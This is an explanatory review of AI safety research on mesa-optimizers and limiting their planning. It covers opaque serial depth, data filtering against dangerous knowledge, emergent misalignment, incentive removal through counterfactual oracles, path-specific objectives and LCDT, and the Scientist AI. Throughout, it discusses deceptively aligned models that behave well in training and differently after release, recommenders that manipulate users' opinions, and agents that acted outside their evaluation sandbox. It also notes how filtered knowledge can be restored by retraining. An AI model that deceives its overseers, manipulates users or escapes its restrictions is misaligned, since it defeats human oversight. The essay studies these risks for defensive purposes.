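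*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of dependent operations a model can perform between points that people can read. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three operations in a row: four pairs, then two pairs, then one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Text length has little effect on these bounds, since doubling it adds only 8 for the smallest model.

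Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made the definition more exact in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). They specified what counts as readable. The model must have learned from human material to produce its output at that point, nobody may have added new symbols without an ordinary meaning, and nobody may have changed the model to treat the output as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

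depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms round up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the width raises it by only 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its internal activity back into itself instead of writing words. If the 60-layer model did this 1,000 times, its opaque depth would be about 4.9 million. Written reasoning of the same length would leave it at 4,920, because people can read every intermediate word. A *looped* transformer runs the same layers several times before each token, so its depth falls in between and grows with the number of loops.

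Sheffield and colleagues found that depth had grown slowly in open models, and that none of those that reason in writing had a depth above 17,000. OpenAI doesn't publish the design of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Sheffield and colleagues report that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They also note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They think Astra may be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and that this may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

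A model's measured opaque depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. Its opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can understand the intermediate drafts, and 28.6 times if they can't.

These numbers measure capacity, not planning. They count operations as small as one addition, and nobody knows how many a network needs to consider one more move. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some limit: under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve every case of certain planning problems. But a network may handle familiar cases with learned shortcuts. Developers can also train a model to do several written steps of reasoning in one pass, and Sheffield and colleagues confirm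 that this does not change their measure. Unwritten planning could therefore grow while the depth stayed constant.

Opaque depth also doesn't change if written reasoning becomes garbled during training. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that developers can calculate before training begins. Low opaque depth means that long chains of reasoning have to pass through text, but someone still has to check that the text makes sense.

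### Does short lookahead lead to long lookahead?

Limiting lookahead is a useful safeguard only if training does not later extend it. Maxwell worried in 2020 that a program that looks a few steps ahead may differ only slightly from one that looks many steps ahead, so training might easily turn the first into the second. His intuition was that this could hold for recurrent networks, which apply the same computation repeatedly, but not for transformers such as GPT-3, and a commenter agreed.

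Maxwell's distinction makes sense in a simple case. Suppose a recurrent maze agent extends each promising route by one junction, drops the worst routes and repeats. To look twenty junctions ahead instead of two, it only needs to repeat the same step more often. A transformer has separate parameters in each layer, so it has to learn the step again for each repetition. If one extension takes four layers, a 60-layer transformer has room for at most fifteen extensions, and training will add each one only if it improves the score.

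Games provide some evidence. The Sokoban agent was recurrent, and it played better when researchers gave it extra time to compute, as Maxwell's worry would predict. But Leela's chess network is a transformer, and it uses similar mechanisms for near and distant moves, up to seven moves ahead. So a transformer can evidently extend its lookahead too, within the limits of its layers. In language models, researchers have found mostly short plans that serve one task at a time.

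The number of possibilities also limits long lookahead in both kinds of network. With three turnings at each junction, looking two junctions ahead means comparing 9 routes, and looking twenty ahead means comparing about 3.5 billion. Repeating a step is easy, but the agent must separately learn to judge well which routes to drop.

Maxwell's exception for transformers covers only what happens before a model outputs a token. A model that reasons in writing runs the same network again after every token, so the whole system works in a loop. It can write a plan of twenty steps instead of two without extra layers, if it can keep writing without losing track of the plan. Maxwell's worry therefore applies to written planning much more than it did to GPT-3. Looped transformers and latent reasoning would extend that worry to planning that nobody can read. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even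 doubling a model's depth by looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

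## What does restricting the domain achieve?

Leela's chess network can look seven moves ahead, but it can only plan chess. Its input is a board and its output is a move, so it has no way to represent the person it plays against or the computer it runs on. In 2020, Krueger saw little need to worry about lookahead until it began to include the hardware, people or other things outside the software. If he was right, an optimizer restricted to a domain like chess might be acceptable however far ahead it searches.

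Developers can restrict what a system learns about, what they train it to do, or what it can act on. Leela's developers restricted all three. Its network learned only from chess positions, training rewarded only good chess, and the program can only move pieces. If developers instead trained a general language model further to play chess and connected it to a computer, only its latest training would be restricted to chess. The model would retain information about people and machines from its earlier training, and it could run commands that have nothing to do with chess.

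### Early proposals

Krueger suggested training a system on a fixed dataset instead of data that its developers collect as it runs. Suppose a model has to predict temperatures in a data center. In its records, rooms with fast fans are warmer because the staff turn up the fans when it gets hot. A model that has only these records may infer that fans heat rooms, whereas one that controls the fans can slow them down, measure the rise in temperature, and so learn how to change its surroundings.

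A fixed dataset prevents the model from experimenting, but it doesn't limit the subjects the model can learn about. If the records include an engineer's manual, the model can read that fans cool rooms. GPT-3 learned from a fixed collection of text that described computers, companies and people at length. Krueger had in mind a system that would still know little about its surroundings, which hardly describes a model that has read much of the web. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train agents on the results of the agents' own actions, which is the kind of data Krueger wanted to avoid.

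*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a stricter plan called *STEM AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to make sure it represents nothing outside those subjects. Such a model could be very capable in its field but bad at tricking people, because it would not have learned in detail how they behave.

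Hubinger did not think this confinement would be enough, because a model that works only on its own problems could still build another model with a wider scope. For example, a system asked for a better way to run a chemical plant might design a learning program that could learn about the plant's operators. Hubinger saw two ways to deal with this: prevent all mesa-optimization, or ensure that every mesa-optimizer is completely short-sighted. On this view, restricting the domain can't replace those measures, but it might make them easier, since he thought a model that has to represent agents such as people is more likely to become an agent itself.

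In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant had made a broader case for keeping knowledge of people out of AI systems. Their main concern was that a system's work is harder to check if the system models humans. They imagine asking an advanced AI to design a city's transit system. The reviewers want to approve the design only if it is good, but a system that knows a lot about people can also win their approval with a design that merely looks good.

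Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the designs a system might produce are good and that reviewers approve all of those. If 5% of the bad designs also get through, the share of approved designs that are good is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

If the system has learned what reviewers like, and half of its bad designs now get through, the share falls to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 18%

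Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high score is no longer good evidence of what the student knows. Removing human models would not fully solve the problem, because developers who reject bad-looking designs and then adjust the system are still selecting, over many rounds, for designs that fool them. But this pressure is weaker than the pressure from a system that models its reviewers while it works.

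They also worried that a small programming mistake could do more harm in a system that understands people well, because such a system is closer to one that manipulates them. They thought that modeling people adds only a little to the risk that a planner will arise inside the system. Hubinger argued more generally that a predictive model probably has to run some kind of optimization to answer questions such as "what is the best action for this person to take?"

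It may be very hard to keep information about people out of a model. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a transit system is for people, so its designer has to know something about them, and that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever wrote them. A ban on human models could also rule out a useful safeguard, human oversight of a system's reasoning as it learns, because the system would probably learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them.

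Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and otherwise not at all. That makes partially restricting what a system learns about people look unattractive. A system that knows a little about people might learn what they like to see without learning what they want.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can keep a subject out of a general model by deleting text about it before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

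They listed keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained at least two of those keywords. Their stronger filter deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier and deleted only 4.96% of the documents in that stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

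The researchers tested the models on a standard multiple-choice test. They first had to repair it, because a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. In one repaired version, where a model has to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models' ignorance also lasted. The researchers retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards had been added later. One such safeguard, *circuit breaking*, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous material. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the forbidden subject.

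However, the filtered models could easily use the missing knowledge when someone gave it to them. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put a passage containing the answer to each one in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

This failure matters more for mesa-optimization than the success against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues were mainly worried about people who download a model and try to make it dangerous. With a mesa-optimizer, the worry is that the model itself will use whatever information it receives to pursue its own objective. Filtering removes facts that a search could use but leaves the search intact. A model with web access can look up the missing facts without any retraining.

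### Newer filtering results

Later experiments have made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents instead gave a figure of about one-thirtieth.

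The filtered models could still produce medical words but rarely used them correctly. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their knowledge of biology declined slightly, but their knowledge of other subjects did not. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging because many safeguards get weaker as models become more capable.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. At about a billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. It also lost slightly more of its knowledge of biology than with filtering alone.

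Even with a twentyfold improvement, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training data, and far less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The two token counts are hard to compare because Glarou and Jaggi measured a small model's ability to predict medical articles, which is probably easier to restore than the ability to answer questions about them.

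In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on specialist models that learn from proteins' amino acid sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change what a protein does. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

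Most of the lost performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one, though the unfiltered model may not have learned much about those proteins from the viral data anyway. Deleting a category from the data therefore doesn't guarantee that it will reduce performance equally on everything in that category. Retraining on viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

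Doing this still requires suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset for their own test and its questions together cost over $200,000 to make. A filter could seriously hinder an attacker who has to collect the missing information from scratch but barely hinder one who already has it.

### Knowledge and habits

Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which developers can delete, while general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge.

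If that is right, filtering is unlikely to remove a habit of planning, because examples of people planning run through most human writing.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on old text. The training data consisted of 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases (Boing Boing, *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930*, 2026). That data should contain nothing about electronic computers, so the model would struggle to make plans about its own hardware. But it contains a great deal about people, including how they bargain with and deceive one another. Choosing data by date therefore removes one of Krueger's concerns but does little about the other.

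### Facts a model can work out for itself

A model may also work out facts that its developers deleted. There was an early hint of this in GPT-2. Rathi and Radford recount that it trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from the scraps of French in some of them, such as a quoted sentence.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can infer something that isn't in any document. They gave five real cities made-up names and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict how far each was from other cities. In one example, "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney, which puts it on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows it to the two points where two circles cross, and a third normally determines which one. The city can be identified as Paris only by combining several examples.

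The researchers trained ten versions of the model, each on 25,225 examples, or about 5,000 for each hidden city. They left out every known city within 2,000 km of a hidden one so that the model couldn't get the answer from a near neighbor. They then asked the models what country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The models answered such questions correctly more often than a baseline based on shuffled questions, although they had seen no such questions in training and wrote out no reasoning.

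The ability was unreliable. In another task, the model had to infer mathematical functions from input-output pairs and failed to learn some of them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so newer models may be better still. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extended this work, reporting that language models can use facts stated in earlier training data to draw conclusions about examples of behavior they see later.

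These results don't show that a model could reconstruct a whole subject. GPT-3.5's training had already covered where Paris is and what Parisians eat, so the model only had to connect that information to a new name. A model trained without any geography would have had nothing to connect. Inference is therefore a bigger problem when developers delete a few dangerous facts from a broad dataset than when they train a model on chess games alone.

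Treutlein and colleagues also point out that the inference is hard to monitor. The fact does not appear explicitly in the training data, and the model can use it without stating it. A developer who searched the data for "Paris" would find nothing linking it to City 50337.

### Narrow training, broad behavior

Developers sometimes try to restrict a model by training it further on a single task, but this can change the model far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues named one such effect *emergent misalignment* in 2025. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes their finding and similar ones from two other papers. In these studies, training a model on bad behavior in one area, such as writing insecure code, giving risky financial advice or cheating to earn reward, made it misaligned in many others.

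The effect isn't limited to bad behavior. In another experiment from the same paper, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it then behaved as if it came from that century in other contexts too. Models can sometimes also describe what they have learned, even though nobody described it to them. One that had learned to write insecure code generated the sentence "The code I write is insecure."

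One possible explanation is that, as with the red doors in the maze, the training data fits more than one rule. A set of insecure programs fits the rule "write insecure code", but it also fits "act like someone who doesn't care about harming users". Training on one task therefore doesn't guarantee an objective confined to that task.

But these experiments all started with models that had already learned about the world in general. A network trained only on chess games can't start giving reckless financial advice, because it has learned nothing about money. The experiments also didn't show an internal search moving from one task to another. Hanna and Ameisen found that language models learn separate planning mechanisms for different tasks. A model's planning may stay local while its general dispositions spread. If so, the evidence about planning would be little help in predicting how far a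 bad objective could reach.

### Restricting what a model can act on

Limiting what a model can do can make it harmless even if it knows a lot. Developers can run it on an isolated computer, deny it internet access, or let it choose from only a few actions. These restrictions are only as effective as the barriers that enforce them. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents being evaluated in July had acted on real systems outside the evaluation.

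Another of Hubinger's proposals is to train an agent for a single narrow job and have it halt if it encounters a situation too different from its training. The maze agent that prefers red might then stop at the first blue door. The threshold is hard to set, though. If every new maze counts as too different, the agent is useless, and if a change of color doesn't count, the agent still heads for the nearest red object.

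Even a model that can only produce text can affect the world through the people who read it. How dangerous this is depends on what the model has learned. Suppose a system produces mathematical proofs, and a simple program checks each one. If the system has learned nothing about people, it can do little except succeed or fail. A general language model doing the same task could write a comment in its proof that persuades a mathematician to do something unrelated to the proof. Restricting a model's actions works much better when its developers have also restricted what it learns.

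### Specialists and general assistants

Some valuable systems don't need to know about people. Hubinger gives protein folding as an example and suggests that the benefits of a purely scientific system could exceed those of any other kind of advanced AI. Someone might still use such a system to design a harmful virus, but this misuse could happen even if the system had no objective of its own.

Hubinger notes that a purely scientific system could not help align other AI systems, since that work requires thinking about people and what they want. It might speed up technology, including the technology for building more powerful AI, without improving anyone's understanding of how to control such AI. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise doubt that access to a powerful theorem prover or manufacturing system would by itself lead to a good future.

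A general assistant can't work under the same restrictions. To arrange a business trip, it has to understand what its user wants, guess what the user would object to, read messages from other people and make bookings on outside systems. Without knowledge of people, it would not understand the request, and without access to outside systems, it could plan the trip but not book it.

Developers can still remove particular subjects from an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can connect to the model. This would use the weakness they found, which is that a filtered model can work with information someone supplies. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to train a model so that the dangerous knowledge is concentrated in a small part of the network. The developer can then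 offer the complete model to trusted users and remove that part for everyone else.

Both approaches suit subjects that few users need, such as dangerous pathogens. They would not suit the subjects that worried Krueger, people and computers, because almost every request to an assistant involves people and many involve computers.

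## What does removing the incentive to control the world achieve?

An assistant that arranges business trips has to know about people and computers, so its developers can't make it safe by keeping it ignorant. In 2020, Krueger proposed instead letting a system know about the world but removing anything it could gain by controlling the world. To do that, developers first have to find those gains.

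### How to find an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for them with a *causal influence diagram*. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its score, and the rest for relevant facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing affects another. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a fact X if influencing X is a way to change its score. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score:

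decision → X → score

The path may pass through other nodes on the way. Their example is a recommender system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect clicks too:

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The user's later opinions are on the path, so the recommender may have an incentive to influence them. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but they're off the path because no post can change the past. An earlier version of the theory would have counted them anyway. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey et al., 2020) notes that this version included events the agent could not feasibly bring about.

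Suppose the recommender can show a user either 100 balanced posts or 100 angry ones. The balanced posts don't change the user's opinions, but the angry ones make the user angrier and more likely to click on angry posts.

| Posts | Clicks if opinions had not changed | Actual clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 50 |
| Angry | 40 | 70 |

A recommender that earns reward for actual clicks will choose the angry posts. The formal definition of the incentive compares two expected scores:

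E[U with X as it would be under another decision] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the agent's score when it acts optimally. If the recommender still shows the angry posts but the user has the opinions that balanced posts would have produced, clicks fall from 70 to 40. Changing the opinions alone changes the score, so by the definition the recommender has an incentive to control them.

Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the score. A separate model predicts how many clicks the posts would get if the user still had their original opinions, and that number becomes the recommender's score. Balanced posts now score 50 and angry posts 40. The user's later opinions don't affect the score, so the recommender gains nothing by changing them. It still has a reason to find posts that the user likes.

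This works only if the prediction leaves out the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. A commenter on a later forum post about this kind of design warned that restricting the training data could make the recommender much worse.

The criterion shows where an incentive could exist but not how strong it is, and to use it, developers have to know what affects what. The proofs cover only a single decision by a single agent, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) still listed extending them to many decisions and many agents as future work.

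A bigger limit is that an agent can change something without any incentive to do so. Suppose the user would have clicked on 55 of the angry posts even with their original opinions. The redesigned recommender would then choose the angry posts to get those clicks, and the user would still become angrier. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman criticized the redesign on these grounds in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). If the score and the user's opinions carry information about each other, the agent may influence the opinions systematically even though it gains nothing from the change.

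### How a training method can expose an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes incentives that are present from those a learner can discover. An incentive is *present* if some behavior would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner would not learn that behavior more often than chance, even with plenty of capacity and training. For example, a recommender could do better by showing posts that drive away users who are hard to predict, but short-sighted training may never connect those posts with the later improvement.

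The researchers built very simple environments to test whether such incentives stay hidden. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues used myopic training, under which the agent should defect. Cooperation is a bad sign in this test because it means the agent has learned to give up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

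Agents almost always passed the test under ordinary training. The next experiment added *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards were the same and each agent's own learning was still short-sighted, but in large populations with frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that had been cooperating was in a better position when population-based training compared scores, so it was copied.

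Even without a population, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward for each move, failed in 10 of 30 runs. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In the failed runs, the two estimates stayed about equal, at around −0.07, and the agent mostly cooperated. The failures occurred only with a particular starting point; without it, the agent always learned to defect.

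Another test used a prediction task, in which the learner is not supposed to influence anything. The learner had to forecast two random numbers, and the best forecast for each was 0. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one number made the other number less variable in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the later task easier. Learners trained in the ordinary way kept forecasting close to 0, but population-based training often pushed the forecast above 0.5.

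Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that when a learner improves its environment, another learner gets the benefit. The method reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. It also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

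Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a recommender showed articles to ten types of user. The articles changed users' interests and how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and context swapping did little to slow this. The researchers think this was because the copies of the environment diverged, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

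These are toy environments, but they show that developers can't judge the incentives from the reward alone. Anything that selects among models can restore an incentive that the reward leaves out. If a company trains several short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one with the most clicks after a month, it favors recommenders that changed their users in ways that led to more clicks.

### Cutting the path in the training objective

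Everitt and colleagues removed one path from one recommender. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a general method for doing so. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

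score(a) = expected reward if the agent does a, but the delicate part develops as under the default

In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. A path-specific objective treats the person as still blocking the path even if the agent pushes them in, so the short way earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person, but gives it no reason to protect them.

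Removing the incentive to control the world is for cases where nobody can list the bad outcomes. If the bad outcome is known, such as pushing people into rivers, a designer could penalize it directly. The method also differs from rewarding an agent for keeping things as they are. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender with an incentive to preserve people's preferences might try to stop them from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

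Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the recommender simulation where context swapping had failed. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still changed, because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed the same topics more often.

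The method therefore requires the delicate part of the world to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but withstands random fumbling. Nobody knows how to prove that people's beliefs are stable in this sense. Developers would also have to decide which parts of the world are delicate and estimate what would have happened under the default action. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate beyond a single step, so developers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

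Incentives for control can also arise in an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast, but a published forecast of o changes the profit to

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o

If the oracle forecasts 6, investors respond and the profit is 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would do better to forecast 10.5, because the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. It would be choosing the company's profit as well as predicting it. A very capable oracle might also find an answer that persuades its users to give it more control.

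Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a *counterfactual oracle* to remove this incentive. Occasionally, at random, the system erases an answer before anyone reads it. An automatic judge then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

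where I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true value, and S is a scoring rule that favors honest forecasts. Only erased answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. A persuasive message gains it nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way on 26 imaginary companies, using the profit formula above. Its error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not. For the company in the example, it would forecast a profit of 6, and the company would then make 7.8. This is acceptable for warnings, since people want to hear about a disaster that will happen unless they act. But it's a serious weakness when users want to know what will happen after they read the answer.

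The questions must also have answers that the automatic judge can check. If a doctor asks whether a treatment works, someone must test the treatment when nobody sees the oracle's answer. People can't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might predict the effects of the second one's answer. If the system erases only one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

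### Cutting the path in the agent's reasoning

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger tried to remove the incentive from the agent's own reasoning. An agent that follows ordinary causal decision theory picks the action with the best consequences. Their version, "lonely" causal decision theory, does the same but assumes that the agent's action can't affect any decision by another agent or by its own future self. In a causal diagram, the agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its action to such a decision.

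In the earlier grid example, the maze agent at first went to the door only to avoid correction. An LCDT agent that counted its overseers as agents would believe their decision to correct it did not depend on its actions. It would have no reason to pretend, so it would go straight to the red object, and the developers would see that it had the wrong goal.

Unlike the other designs, LCDT applies to whatever objective the agent has. Shimi and Hubinger say that the scores in their diagrams are the agent's internal utility, not a training reward. If a mesa-optimizer used LCDT, it would have no reason to deceive its trainers, even if its objective was wrong.

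Removing the incentive to control the world makes the agent bad at ordinary tasks. It has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes the request won't affect what the person does. If its score depends on a person's approval, it is indifferent between all its actions. Shimi and Hubinger therefore suggest using it mainly to simulate what people or other systems would do.

An LCDT agent can also reason strangely about the consequences of its actions. One commenter imagined such an agent deciding whether to burn someone's kite. The agent can predict that the kite will be gone, but it can't let this change its forecast of what the person will do, so it still expects the person to steer the kite left or right. Another objection was that the agent could predict which of two buttons a person will press and rewire that button, changing the result of the person's decision but not the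 decision itself. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, since it would not expect anyone to react.

LCDT also depends on the agent recognizing other agents. If it modeled a person as a collection of parts, none of which counted as an agent, LCDT would not stop it from manipulating that person. The agent can also still make long-term plans that don't rely on influencing anyone's decisions, such as starting to build a factory. Above all, ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network will use LCDT. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a stronger version might let an overseer check whether a model follows it.

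### Scientist AI

The closest current proposal is the *Scientist AI*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. In the maze with red doors, such a system should report that "reach a door" and "reach something red" both explain the rewards, whereas an agent may adopt one of them.

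Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to help with scientific research and to act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and other software could block the action if that probability is too high.

This would remove the most direct reason for control, since the system gains nothing by making events turn out a certain way. But its answers still affect the people who read them, so it needs something like the counterfactual oracle's protection against self-fulfilling forecasts. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. And if its developers use a large trained network to generate theories or estimate probabilities, that network could contain a mesa-optimizer even if the system as a whole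 is non-agentic. Hubinger's argument that predicting people probably requires some internal optimization applies here too.

### The training objective and the learned objective

All the designs except LCDT remove incentives from the objective that developers train on, but a mesa-optimizer pursues the objective it learned.

Suppose the maze agent finds a pot of red paint. Training rewards it for reaching a door of any color, so the color of the walls doesn't affect its reward. By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, it has no instrumental control incentive on the color. But if the agent has learned to want red things, its own diagram contains a path that the developers' diagram does not:

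decision → color of the walls → red things reached

The agent now has a reason to paint the walls. The theorem is still correct, but it applies to an agent that is optimal for the score in the diagram. Farquhar and colleagues also assume this optimality when they infer that an agent has no incentive to control the delicate part of the world. To apply the criterion to a mesa-optimizer, developers would have to draw the diagram with the mesa-optimizer's learned objective, which they don't know.

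Removing an incentive can still change what a model learns. Suppose developers train a recommender on clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, but the model begins to pursue actual clicks. In the earlier example, it would choose the angry posts because they get 70 actual clicks, but its reward would be only 40, compared with 50 for the balanced posts. Training would then make that choice less likely, and perhaps weaken the objective behind it. MONA similarly took agents that always blocked the camera and trained them to stop.

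This correction depends on the training data. If angry and balanced posts both had a predicted score of 50, training would reward them equally, and a model that pursued actual clicks could keep choosing the angry ones. If no post in training could change anyone's opinions, pursuing actual clicks and pursuing predicted clicks would lead to the same choices during training and differ only after release. A deceptively aligned recommender could also choose balanced posts throughout training and act differently only after release.

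Removing the incentive is still valuable, because inner alignment alone would not make the original recommender safe. A model that perfectly learned to maximize actual clicks would manipulate its users, which its training objective rewarded. A model that correctly learned the redesigned objective would have no incentive to manipulate them. Developers need both a training objective that doesn't reward control and some evidence that the model learned that objective.

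### Does understanding the world lead to controlling it?

Krueger worries that a system with a good model of the world might decide to control it, and the paint example shows how this could happen. An agent that wants red things but knows nothing about paint has no reason to look for any. Once it learns that paint can make things red, it has a reason to look for some, even though neither the training reward nor its objective has changed. Knowledge can therefore give a system a reason to control the world if control would serve an objective it already has.

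A system with no incentive to control the world could know as much as a system that has one. For example, a language model whose only objective is to predict existing text gains nothing by influencing the author. But if its learned objective is to predict text accurately in general, including text not yet written, it could gain by making people write more predictably. Both objectives produce the same forecasts on a fixed set of old texts, so training on those texts can't tell them apart.

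Maxwell had a similar reason for doubting that managing incentives would be enough. He was considering systems that learn human values from data, and he saw no easy way to control the incentives of a mesa-optimizer that develops during such training. Krueger did not explain how his approach would affect an objective that the model had developed on its own.

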